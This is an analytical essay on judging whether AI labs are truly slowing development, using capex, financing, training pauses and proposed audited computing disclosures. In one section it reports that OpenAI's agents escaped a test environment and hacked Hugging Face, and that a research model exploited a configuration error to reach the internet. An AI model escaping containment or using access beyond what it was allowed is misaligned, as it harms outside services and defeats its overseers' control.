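Pressure on cash grew quickly in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta's combined free cash flow fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, Finance.ua reports. Amazon's was minus $33.5 billion. (The widely quoted figure of minus $42 billion covers twelve months.) Microsoft still had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capex could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24. UBS thinks this strain has raised the risk that AI spending will fall in 2028.

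Lenders are paying for part of the construction. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. In the spring, investors placed $96 billion of orders for $25 billion of Meta's bonds. Xataka's *Meta, Google y Amazon podían permitirse derrochar en IA* reports that the cost of insuring Meta's debt against default had reached a record by late October.

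Higher interest rates alone would not force a hyperscaler to stop building. An extra percentage point on $100 billion of new debt would cost $1 billion a year, which is small beside Meta's capex of $135–145 billion. A threat to the company's credit rating would matter more, and a board might trim its building plans to protect the rating. Smaller cloud companies are more exposed, and UDN reports fears that lenders would start to withdraw from them. If lenders did withdraw, labs and hyperscalers could lose capacity they still wanted.

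Planned share sales can push a company to cut capex or to maintain it. Meta is raising up to $97.5 billion, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). About $60 billion of that would come from gradual sales at market prices, starting no earlier than the first quarter of 2027. If a capex cut lifted the share price by 10%, Meta could raise the same $60 billion with 9% fewer shares. But Meta has told buyers that the offering supports its investment in AI infrastructure, so a deep cut might annoy them.

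The timing of a cut therefore affects how a rival should interpret it. Just before a sale, a company has an extra motive to please the market. Soon after a sale, it has plenty of cash, so a cut is less likely to reflect a lack of money and somewhat more likely to reflect restraint. Meta (2026) describes the use of the proceeds as "general corporate purposes", which would leave the company free to spend less on chips than investors expect.

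Suppliers who finance their customers usually want spending to continue. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have shown interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares. That is about 5% of the planned total and would give them little power over Meta, which they depend on for orders. A lab that relies on its suppliers for both financing and computing is in a weaker position than Meta. If it cut its orders, it would risk future funding, so the cut would be better evidence of restraint than one that every backer wanted.

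Executives' pay gives them a more personal motive in capex decisions. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that US companies' investment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares were due to vest (become free to sell). A rival can look up vesting schedules and bonus targets in a company's annual proxy statement. A capex cut directly benefits executives whose bonuses depend on free cash flow, but it is likely to reduce the pay of those whose bonuses depend on cloud revenue.

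### Who can resist investors

*Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.6% of Meta's votes, so other shareholders can't remove him. Meta has also created a class of non-voting shares. *Meta plans nonvoting shares, eyeing more stock sales* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the company can sell them without diluting his control. Alphabet's founders hold about half of its votes. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so unhappy investors could try to replace their directors.

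A cut at Meta is therefore slightly better evidence of restraint than the same cut at Amazon, because Zuckerberg has voting control and could have refused to make it. But Meta now needs outside money, and he can't force anyone to buy new shares, so he has more reason to listen to investors than he did when the advertising business paid for everything.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, such as Meta, Alphabet or Amazon, can usually slow AI development for safety without breaking the law. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A board could reasonably conclude that a dangerous model would bring lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort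 to monitor safety risks central to the business.

A board that gave up profit purely for the public's benefit would be in a weaker legal position. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court rejected a takeover defense that the controlling owners of the listings site Craigslist had justified by the site's community mission rather than by value to shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage Meta might do to investors' other holdings. The court dismissed the claim and held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company.

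These cases give an ordinary company's lawyers a reason to describe a safety slowdown as good for long-term shareholder value. A rival would then struggle to distinguish the slowdown from a cut made for commercial reasons, even if the company were sincere.

Anthropic can be more open about its motive for a spending cut because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware law protects their decision about that balance if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Anthropic also designed a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. None of this obliges Anthropic to slow down, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests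 that some investors may value its shares less because it is a public benefit corporation. But since Anthropic can lawfully cite safety as its reason for a cut, its failure to do so would be stronger evidence against restraint than Meta's would be.

### Checking a cut for investor pressure

A rival should record what investors want before a company announces a capex cut, because afterwards it may choose the account of the market that suits its preferred conclusion. Useful measures include the share of fund managers who want more capex, how the market reacted when the company last raised its capex forecast, and what analysts predict for the next forecast. If analysts already expected the cut, the company may just have been giving investors what they wanted.

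The next check is where the money went. If the company buys back shares or repays debt soon afterward, it was probably responding to shareholders or lenders. For a company that is selling shares, as Meta is, the equivalent would be a smaller sale. This evidence is fairly weak, because a company that cut capex out of restraint would also have spare cash and might return it to investors. The order of events can help, since a company that announced a buyback first and then cut capex to pay for it probably had financial reasons for the cut.

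Comparing peers can show whether they faced the same pressure. If Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all cut capital spending in the same quarter while their free cash flow was negative, a cash shortage would be the obvious explanation, unless they had also announced a joint slowdown. If Microsoft alone cut spending while its cash flow was positive and its customers were still waiting for capacity, the financial explanation would be much weaker.

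Research spending is the most useful check. A company that cuts capex but keeps increasing its research computing is probably saving money elsewhere to protect its frontier work. If research spending falls too, the rival should look at salaries separately, because a smaller research payroll may help pay for more chips. *Same Capex, Different Denominators* reports that Zuckerberg told staff Meta's 2026 layoffs were about capital spending.

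Suppose that, among companies that cut capex, 50% of the restrained ones and 10% of the unrestrained ones also reduce research computing. In a market that favors cuts, seeing a company reduce research computing would raise the probability of restraint from 11% to about 38%. If the company were also cutting advertising, travel and other research to meet an earnings target, perhaps 40% of unrestrained companies would reduce research computing, and the probability would rise to only about 13%.

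## A test case from the AI training pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for safety reasons and later said so publicly. Anthropic and several of the labs' suppliers have since published figures for those months. If the labs' statements are accurate, a rival can test the method on real pauses.

### What the labs paused

The pauses followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI first stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

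| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI says its coming model, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities, and slows its release |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause and says its largest planned reinforcement-learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
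| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a second pause |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it has resumed |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and the two-week pause had apparently ended before it was announced. OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". By 1 September it had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

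The second pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool.

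OpenAI announced the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, 22 days after it happened. A rival relying on the company's announcements could have believed on 22 October that the pause had lasted a month.

By its own account, OpenAI showed restraint, because it slowed down when it could have carried on. But both pauses were for repairs, and training resumed once the company considered its systems secure. The pauses provide little evidence about whether OpenAI has chosen a slower pace for the long run, which matters more to a rival deciding whether to slow down too.

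### What companies reported for the same months

None of the figures that the labs' suppliers or Anthropic reported would have told a reader that a pause had occurred.

| Company | Period | Figure | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July–September | Capex of $78.7 billion | Up 44% |
| Alphabet | July–September | Capex of $51.4 billion | Up 14% |
| Microsoft | July–September | Capex of $45.2 billion | Up 10% |
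| Anthropic | July–September | Computing bill of $9.9 billion | Up 77% |
| Nvidia | August–October | Revenue forecast of $108 billion, made on 26 August | Up 12% |

The three hyperscalers in the table and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the quarter, which Fitzgerald calls a record. Nvidia made its forecast eight days after OpenAI announced the first pause. Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI, closed its quarter on 31 August, so OpenAI's second pause falls in Oracle's next quarter, which ends on 30 November.

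OpenAI's pauses were also small compared with the whole market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that about half of OpenAI's computing went to research that year. If those shares still held and OpenAI had stopped all its research during both pauses, which together lasted 25 of the quarter's 92 days, it would have idled about 1.4–2% of the world's AI computing power, averaged over the quarter. Suppliers with long-term contracts would still have collected their payments.

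Anthropic is the only lab that both paused some training and published accounts for the period. Computing cost it 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, and revenue grew by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Idle machines could produce similar figures, but Anthropic attributed the higher cost to expensive short-term capacity, and a lab with idle machines would be unlikely to buy as much of it as Anthropic did. Zvi attributes the slower growth to unpopular Claude models and competition from Astra, among other things. These explanations are more likely than a pause in some training environments, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

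OpenAI's new safeguards may even have raised its costs. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. If a lab spent $1 billion on such activity, monitoring would add about $200 million. The lab's spending would rise because it had become more cautious, while a rival might expect it to fall.

### Two ways to misread the period

A rival that looked only at capex would have missed the pauses. With the invented numbers used earlier, seeing no capex cut lowers the probability of restraint from 50% to about 32%. A rival that applied those numbers to the record spending by OpenAI's suppliers would have become less confident that OpenAI had paused, even though it had just done so. Because a short training pause barely affects capex, the probability should have stayed near 50%.

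The same rival could have mistakenly seen restraint at Microsoft. Microsoft lowered its capex forecast by $15 billion in late July because of lease accounting, and by another $5 billion in late October because of late deliveries. The first change came soon after the Hugging Face attack, and the other came after OpenAI's second pause. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's main suppliers, so a reader could easily have assumed that OpenAI was training less and Microsoft needed fewer chips.

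If the rival had treated both as unexplained cuts, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, and multiplied the ratios, it would have raised its estimated probability of restraint at Microsoft from 5% to 46%, when the estimate should have stayed at 5%.

Amodei gave a financial reason for Anthropic's caution about buying computing power, but a rival comparing the labs' budgets might similarly have mistaken it for a safety decision. In February, he said that he could not buy $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027, because Anthropic would go bankrupt if its revenue reached only $800 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that he accepted the risk of being unable to meet all the demand for AI and acknowledged spending less than some competitors.

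### Would a longer pause show?

The shortness of these pauses only partly explains why they would be hard to detect in quarterly accounts, because OpenAI's two pauses together took up 27% of the third quarter. If its research computing had cost nothing on those days, its research computing bill for the quarter would have been about 27% lower, and outsiders might well have noticed if OpenAI published accounts. The real saving was probably much smaller, since some research continued and labs often pay for capacity whether or not they use it.

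What a six-month pause would do to the accounts depends mainly on how the lab used the freed machines.

| | Machines serve customers | Machines do safety research | Machines stand idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's research expense | Falls | Little change | Little change, if the lab still counts the machines as research |
| Lab's revenue | Rises at first, if customers are waiting | Growth may slow as new models arrive later | Growth may slow as new models arrive later |
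| Lab's computing bill | Little change | Little change | Falls only if the lab gives up short-term capacity |
| Suppliers' capex | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Suppose Anthropic moved half of its research computing to customers from January to June 2027. If its total computing bill stayed at the third-quarter level, and two thirds of it had been going to research, training and internal use, that share would fall from about $6.5 billion a quarter to $3.3 billion. It grew about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026, so readers would probably notice if it halved. The report for January to March would be due around the middle of May, before the pause ended.

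Canceling only the final training runs would be much harder to detect. If those runs take 10–20% of research computing, as estimated, canceling them would free about $0.7–1.3 billion a quarter at Anthropic. The company could move about $0.5 billion between research and serving customers just by changing how it allocates 5% of its computing bill.

Suppliers' capex probably wouldn't fall during a six-month pause. A lab that expected to resume in July would want to keep its place in the queue for machines due the following year, especially since, as Epoch AI points out, lead times are getting longer. If the lab did cancel some orders, suppliers' capex might not show it for eight to 17 months. Fitzgerald expects the four hyperscalers to spend about $1 trillion in 2027 "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". Interrupting training wouldn't change that forecast much unless labs also lowered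 their plans for growth.

### Calling for slower progress while buying computing power

Anthropic signed for more computing power around the time its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), doesn't forbid this. It defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it. That definition sets no limit on spending, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay does consider limits on inputs, which would presumably include computing power, but it concedes that these may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

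The newspaper objects that nobody can measure compliance with the speed limit Amodei wants for AI systems that improve their successors. He compares the limit to the SALT treaties, but those capped nuclear missiles, which satellites can count, and no outside instrument can measure a rate of self-improvement.

Other critics doubted that the company would make sacrifices for its principles. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors that it could sell into a $30 trillion market. He added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay the company's listing. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Anthropic had committed only to being watched, and that any real slowing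 depended on other companies and governments.

Anthropic's record gives these critics some support. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but weakened that promise in February. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay, although his lab xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

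In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement and said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also acknowledged that leading the industry lets Anthropic do more to improve other companies' safety practices but also speeds the industry up. The argument that leading improves safety could justify almost any purchase of computing power, so a rival should give it little weight as evidence of restraint.

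The best defense of buying more computing power is that a lab can use it for something other than making stronger models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could require labs to devote set shares of their computing power to outside customers and to safety research, leaving only the rest for improving capabilities. Labs could then slow down without giving up machines or much of their revenue. This defense addresses the charge of inconsistency, but not the worry that Anthropic's contracts push it to keep releasing new models.

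The blog Continuations defends a slowdown on different grounds. It argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, while the capex needed to stay competitive keeps growing. Every lab would therefore gain if all slowed together, but a lab that slowed alone would fall behind. On this view, a lab might reasonably keep spending until there is an agreement and then cut back.

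The two defenses lead to different predictions. If labs agreed to slow down and Continuations is right, their new computing commitments should shrink, and suppliers' capex should eventually fall too. If they adopted the AI Futures Project's plan, capex could keep rising through a real slowdown. In that case, a rival would learn more from how the labs divided their computing power than from how much they bought.

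## Making restraint visible in the accounts

Labs don't have to publish how they divide their computing power, so a lab that wanted to convince rivals it had slowed down would have to volunteer the figures. Its annual report is the best place for them, because false statements there carry more legal risk than false statements in a blog post. Oil companies, electricity companies and bond issuers already publish comparable figures, and their experience suggests what would work.

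### One definition of spending

The easiest step is for a lab to keep one definition of spending and give the cause of every change in the total. The definition should cover every machine the lab uses, rented or owned. Otherwise a lab that moved from renting to building its own data centers, as Anthropic plans to, could report a falling rental bill while its computing power grew.

Microsoft's forecast for 2026 shows what such an explanation could look like:

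| Microsoft's capex forecast for calendar 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| April forecast | 190 |
| Change in lease accounting | −15 |
| Late deliveries | −5 |
| Deliberate slowing of frontier training | 0 |
| October forecast | 170 |

Microsoft gave the first two explanations on its earnings calls, but the line for deliberate slowing is hypothetical. If a company published that line every quarter, even when it was zero, readers would no longer have to guess what its silence meant. The finance department already knows most of the reasons, so reporting them would take little extra work, though suppliers might not like having their delays published. The main risk is that a company short of customers would report an ordinary spending cut as restraint.

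US oil companies follow a stricter version of this rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure by Registrants Engaged in Oil and Gas Producing Activities* (2009) requires them all to report reserves in the same categories and describe material changes in their undeveloped reserves. Companies can still report false figures under fixed definitions. In 2004 Shell admitted that about a fifth of the reserves it had called proved did not meet the SEC's definition, and it later paid the SEC $120 million. Without an official definition, the SEC would have found it much harder to show that Shell's figures were wrong.

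### Computing cost by use

A rival would learn most if a lab reported its computing costs separately for frontier training, other research and serving customers. Anthropic's accounts roughly separate research from serving customers, but not frontier training from other research. Outsiders have to estimate costs from whatever figures are available. For 2025, Epoch AI treated a press report of Anthropic's spending on model training as the company's entire research computing cost, and calculated the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40%.

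A lab needs to publish the rule it uses to split computing costs between uses. It could count the hours its chips spend on each use, adjust them for each chip's computing power, and charge every hour at one average price. This would prevent the lab from making research look cheaper by assigning it the cheapest machines. The rule should also settle doubtful cases in advance. For example, generating synthetic data for a new frontier model uses machines in much the same way as answering customers, but it should be counted as frontier training.

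A lab that schedules all its work on one shared pool of machines probably records most of this already. Publishing it would mainly hurt the lab commercially, because customers could work out its profit on serving them and ask for lower prices, and suppliers would see how much of its demand it could postpone. Competitors might notice a jump in training before a major release. Publishing the split once a year would hide the timing, but rivals would then have to wait longer for evidence of a slowdown.

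### Commitments by start date and exit terms

A single total for future leases and purchases can hide a two-year delay, so a restrained lab should list its commitments by the year the capacity starts and the cost of exiting them. If the lab has lowered its plans, its firm commitments for later years should shrink first, while machines it has already ordered keep arriving.

Suppliers could use this information against the lab. A landlord who saw that the lab had no capacity starting in 2029 could charge it more, and one who saw that other suppliers had accepted cheap exit terms would know the lab could leave. Grouping the contracts by year, without naming suppliers, would reduce the problem. The lab could also mislead readers by negotiating exit rights it never meant to use, which would make its plans look more flexible than they were.

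Oil companies must explain why they have left material reserves undeveloped for five years or more, and the SEC's staff sometimes reject the explanation. In a conference presentation, Olds reproduces a staff comment telling one company that low prices and a lack of capital did not appear to support the way it had classified its reserves. The staff could similarly question a lab that kept postponing its data centers, but they have no official definition of frontier training to judge the lab's explanation by.

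### A ceiling set in advance

When a lab reports a fall in training only after the fact, readers have to guess whether the lab intended it. Announcing a ceiling in January and reporting against it a year later would at least show readers that the lab planned to hold back. The ceiling should limit computing power, not dollars, because falling prices would let the lab train more under the same dollar limit.

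If a competitor pulls ahead, a lab with a public ceiling on its computing must either fall behind or publicly break its word. Competitors would also learn how much computing they needed to surpass the lab, and a precise public limit could raise antitrust questions. The easiest way for a lab to cheat is to set the ceiling above what it already planned to use. It could also delay a large run from December to January to stay under an annual limit, but using a three-year average would discourage this.

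### Bonds with a penalty for missing a target

A lab could attach a price to its ceiling by borrowing on terms that get worse if it breaks the limit. Companies already do this with environmental targets, through sustainability-linked bonds. In February 2025 the Italian electricity company Enel borrowed €750 million until 2031 at 3% interest. The rate rises to 3.25% if Enel misses either of two targets, according to the terms that Enel (2025) published:

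- at least 80% of its capex from 2025 to 2027 must meet the European Union's official definition of sustainable investment;
- its power generation must emit no more than 115 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour at the end of 2027.

The higher rate applies from the first interest period after an outside verifier reports the result. The capex target is a useful model for a lab because it limits how a company divides its spending without limiting the total.

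Both targets look easy to meet. *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2025), from the energy finance research institute IEEFA, reports that Enel had already beaten them in 2024, when 83.8% of its capex qualified and it emitted 101 grams per kilowatt-hour. Enel's emissions rate could rise 14% from that level without triggering the penalty.

Other issuers have chosen weak targets too. Only 14% of the bonds in Climate Bonds Initiative's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2024) met that organization's climate standard, and some issuers had already reached their targets when they borrowed. In 2023 the pipeline company Enbridge promised to cut its emissions intensity by 35% between 2018 and 2030. It had already cut intensity by 27% by the end of 2021, according to Investment Magazine's *SLBs and the often tenuous link to sustainability*.

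But some targets were hard enough that companies missed them. Enel's limit for 2023 was 148 grams, but it emitted 160, mainly because it burned more coal than expected, according to Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event*. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* argues that such misses disprove the belief that the targets are generally easy. In *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) found that after issuing these bonds, companies cut their carbon intensity about seven percentage points a year faster than other companies. That is the best evidence that the bonds work, although companies that expect to cut emissions may also be more willing to issue them.

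The penalties are small. Missing the 2023 target raised Enel's interest rate by 0.25 percentage points on about $11 billion of bonds, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. The expected cost was $27 million a year, which Leung (2024) called insignificant to Enel's finances.

A lab would need a much larger penalty than Enel's. In Berrada and colleagues' model, a company makes the effort to meet its target only if the penalty, multiplied by the resulting increase in its chance of success, exceeds the cost of the effort. If staying under a ceiling costs a lab $1 billion a year in lost profit and raises its chance of meeting the target from 10% to 90%, the penalty must be more than $1.25 billion a year. On $10 billion of bonds, that is 12.5 percentage points of extra interest, 50 times Enel's.

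The lab's bondholders would profit if it broke its limit, because they would receive the penalty. The lab could promise the penalty to a charity instead, as some bonds allow. Climate Bonds Initiative also warns about clauses that let issuers repay before the test date or leave acquisitions out of the target. A lab whose target excluded acquisitions could buy a competitor and continue training there.

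Issuers can also stop making these promises. In September 2025 Enel issued $4.5 billion in bonds without any targets and said it "no longer needs" such instruments, according to PV Tech's *Enel issues US$4.5 billion bond, says it ‘no longer needs’ sustainability financing* (2025). The penalties on its existing bonds remained in force.

### Cancellations, fees and resold capacity

If a lab cancels an order to slow down, it should publish the size of the order, the cancellation fee and the reason. Securities law may not require any of this, even for a multibillion-dollar cancellation. The lab should also report the contracts it signed in the same period, in case they replace the canceled machines. Investors may read the news as a sign of weak demand, and the lab's other suppliers will learn what fee it was willing to pay.

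Labs should report resold capacity on its own line and describe the buyer, since the buyer might be another frontier lab that uses it for training. A lab could also sell capacity to a related company and rent it back, so the line should cover any arrangement that lets the lab keep using the machines.

Oil companies must report the wells they are drilling, including those they have temporarily suspended. A lab could list its suspended training runs in the same way, with the planned size of each. Such a list would have revealed OpenAI's pauses in 2026, which did not show up in its suppliers' accounts. But competitors would also learn how large a model the lab was planning, and the lab could pad the list with runs it never seriously intended to finish.

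### Examination by an auditor

Accountants can give two levels of assurance on figures outside the financial statements. For limited assurance, they carry out fewer checks and report whether they noticed any material error. For reasonable assurance, they test the figures much more thoroughly and give an opinion on whether they are free of material error, as they do for annual accounts.

Experience with emissions data shows why a lab would want the stronger kind. Of the 50 large bond issuers that Climate Bonds Initiative examined, 48 published their progress, but they often failed to explain changes or were unclear about why they had revised earlier figures. Outside reviewers had checked only part of what they published. A lab could make this year's fall in training cost look larger by revising last year's figure from $10 billion to $11 billion, so its auditor should check the old figures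 as well as the new ones.

In the oil industry, a "reserves audit" ends with an opinion on the company's methods, data and classifications, and on whether its reserve quantities are reasonable. The SEC's *Oil and Gas Reporting Modernization* requires a company to file an outside report only if it says it relied on one. Oil and Gas Investor reports that most companies opposed a proposal to make outside evaluation compulsory. AI labs would probably resist a similar requirement, so a lab that volunteered would stand out.

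The auditor could test the labels by sampling. If 5% of the hours under "other research" were really frontier training, an auditor who traced 60 randomly chosen hours to their jobs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabeled hour. To recognize frontier training, the audit team would need engineers as well as accountants. The team would also need to see some of the lab's most secret work, and the same accounting firm might have competitors as clients. The published opinion need not reveal any of that work.

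A lab could also limit the audit to its own data centers and do its frontier training elsewhere. Third-party reports on oil reserves must state what share of the total they cover, and an audit of a lab's computing should do the same.

### An invented disclosure

The report below is for an imaginary lab, Lab X, which spent $20 billion on computing in 2026. That amount is realistic, since Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. In 2027 Lab X cuts frontier training from 50% to 30% of its computing cost, while its customer business grows.

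| Lab X: computing report for 2027 | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost, billions of dollars** | | | |
| Frontier training | 10.0 (50%) | 7.2 (30%) | −28% |
| Other research | 3.0 (15%) | 3.6 (15%) | +20% |
| Serving customers | 7.0 (35%) | 13.2 (55%) | +89% |
| Total | 20.0 | 24.0 | +20% |
| **Use, billions of H100-equivalent hours** | | | |
| Frontier training | 5.0 | 4.5 | −10% |
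| Other research | 1.5 | 2.25 | +50% |
| Serving customers | 3.5 | 8.25 | +136% |
| Total | 10.0 | 15.0 | +50% |
| Ceiling for frontier training | None | 4.6 | |
| **Contracts, billions of dollars** | | | |
| Not yet started, due to start within a year | 18 | 12 | −33% |
| Not yet started, due to start later | 30 | 26 | −13% |
| Part of these that Lab X can cancel for a fee of 10% or less | 8 | 17 | +113% |
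| Signed during the year | 25 | 12 | −52% |
| Canceled during the year | 0 | 4 | |
| **Other figures, billions of dollars** | | | |
| Cancellation fees (not in computing cost) | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Capacity resold at cost (included in serving customers) | 0 | 1.0 | |
| Revenue, including resales | 20 | 36 | +80% |

Lab X publishes these notes with the table:

- Frontier training includes experiments, synthetic data and unfinished runs for the company's most capable new models. Other research covers safety, smaller models and employees' own use of AI.
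- The company counts hours on all the machines it uses, whoever owns them, and charges every hour at the year's average price.
- It announced the ceiling in January 2027 to slow its development of more capable models, and canceled $4 billion of contracts for the same reason.
- It resold the capacity to a hospital group and two retailers.
- An auditor gave reasonable assurance on the figures for both years, covering 97% of the hours.

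A rival that saw only the total would think Lab X had sped up, because its computing bill rose by 20% and its use of computing power rose by 50%. Only the split shows that frontier training fell. It fell by much less in hours than in dollars, because the average price of an hour dropped from $2.00 to $1.60.

The rival should look first at other research, which grew by 0.75 billion hours while frontier training fell by only 0.5 billion. If all of that growth were really frontier training, frontier training would total 5.25 billion hours, 5% more than in 2026. The claim of restraint therefore depends on how Lab X separates the two categories, and the auditor's opinion on that classification matters more than its opinion on the total.

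Next, the rival should compare the cost of serving customers with revenue. Excluding resold capacity, serving costs rose by 74% and revenue by 75%, which suggests that the growth came from real customers. The rival should then check that the contract figures add up. Lab X began the year with $48 billion of contracts that had not started. During the year, $18 billion of them started, and the company canceled $4 billion and signed $12 billion, which leaves the $38 billion in the table. If a supplier announced a $20 billion contract with Lab X in 2027, the table would be wrong.

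The ceiling is some evidence of Lab X's motive. Lab X might have moved machines to customers because they paid well, but then it would have had little reason to commit to a ceiling in January. It also used 98% of its allowance, so the limit probably constrained it. If it had used only half, a shortage of money or ideas would be a likelier explanation. The audit has a small gap. It did not cover 3% of hours, which come to 0.45 billion, more than enough to break the ceiling.

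### What Lab X could not prove

Even an honest auditor could miss relabeled work. An experiment on a small model may be safety research, a test for the next frontier model, or both, and researchers may not know which until they see the result. A lab could also hide training among the costs of serving customers if serving became more efficient. If Lab X needed 15% less computing to serve the same customers, it could record about $1.8 billion of training as a serving cost without changing the ratio of serving costs to revenue.

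Training on other companies' machines is harder to rule out. An auditor could ask each known supplier to confirm the computing hours it sold to Lab X, but could not ask a supplier that Lab X had never mentioned. A partner might also use Lab X's methods to train a model on its own machines, then license the model to Lab X. Lab X could truthfully report that it had used none of the partner's computing hours.

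Even accurate figures could overstate Lab X's restraint if its training methods improved. If it learned to get the same results from half the computing, its 4.5 billion hours of training in 2027 would achieve as much as 9 billion would have in 2026, 80% more than it used that year. Some of its other research might be aimed at such improvements. Lab X could publish its methods to show how much they had improved, but competitors could then use them to train faster.

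## How rivals respond to announced restraint

Even if Lab X convinced its rivals that it had slowed down, they might respond by buying the machines it gave up. Nobody has measured how frontier AI companies react when a competitor announces that it will add less computing power. But economists have studied capacity announcements by airlines, car makers and paper companies, and found that rivals sometimes did the same and sometimes took advantage.

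### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

US airlines are the closest parallel, because their executives discussed capacity on the same kind of earnings calls that hyperscalers use for guidance. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, studied the "legacy" carriers, long-established airlines that include American, Delta and United. Their executives often spoke of "capacity discipline", the industry's phrase for holding back growth in seat numbers. Aryal and colleagues used text analysis to record which airlines discussed it on each quarter's calls.

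They then looked at routes where legacy carriers competed, and counted a route as affected only if every legacy carrier flying it had discussed discipline. Suppose American and Delta discuss it but United does not. A route American shares with Delta counts, but one it shares with United doesn't. American has told investors the same thing in both cases. If it offers fewer seats only on the route it shares with Delta, a general plan to shrink can't easily explain the difference.

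Aryal and colleagues found that airlines offered 2.02% fewer seats on routes where all the legacy carriers had discussed capacity discipline, but 1.72% more where only one had. Airlines therefore seem to have followed one another when all of them discussed discipline, but an announcement by one carrier alone did not lead to a cut.

Shared news could explain part of the result. If several airlines expected weak demand on the same routes, they might all talk about discipline and cut seats without influencing one another. The result also depends on how a route is defined. Aryal and colleagues find the fall in seats when they define routes as pairs of airports, but not when they define them as pairs of cities, unless they leave out New York and Washington, which both have several airports.

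The estimates also changed between drafts. *Public Communication and Collusion in the Airline Industry* (2018), an earlier version, estimated that seats fell by 1.13–1.45%. An early summary in ProMarket reported that legacy carriers discussed discipline in 54% of their calls, compared with 40.9% in the later paper. Aryal and colleagues caution that their evidence does not prove collusion.

### Car makers' plans and strikes

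For decades the trade journal *Ward's Automotive Reports* published how many cars each big US manufacturer planned to build, up to six months ahead. *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (Doyle and Snyder, 1999) compared these plans with actual production from 1965 to 1995.

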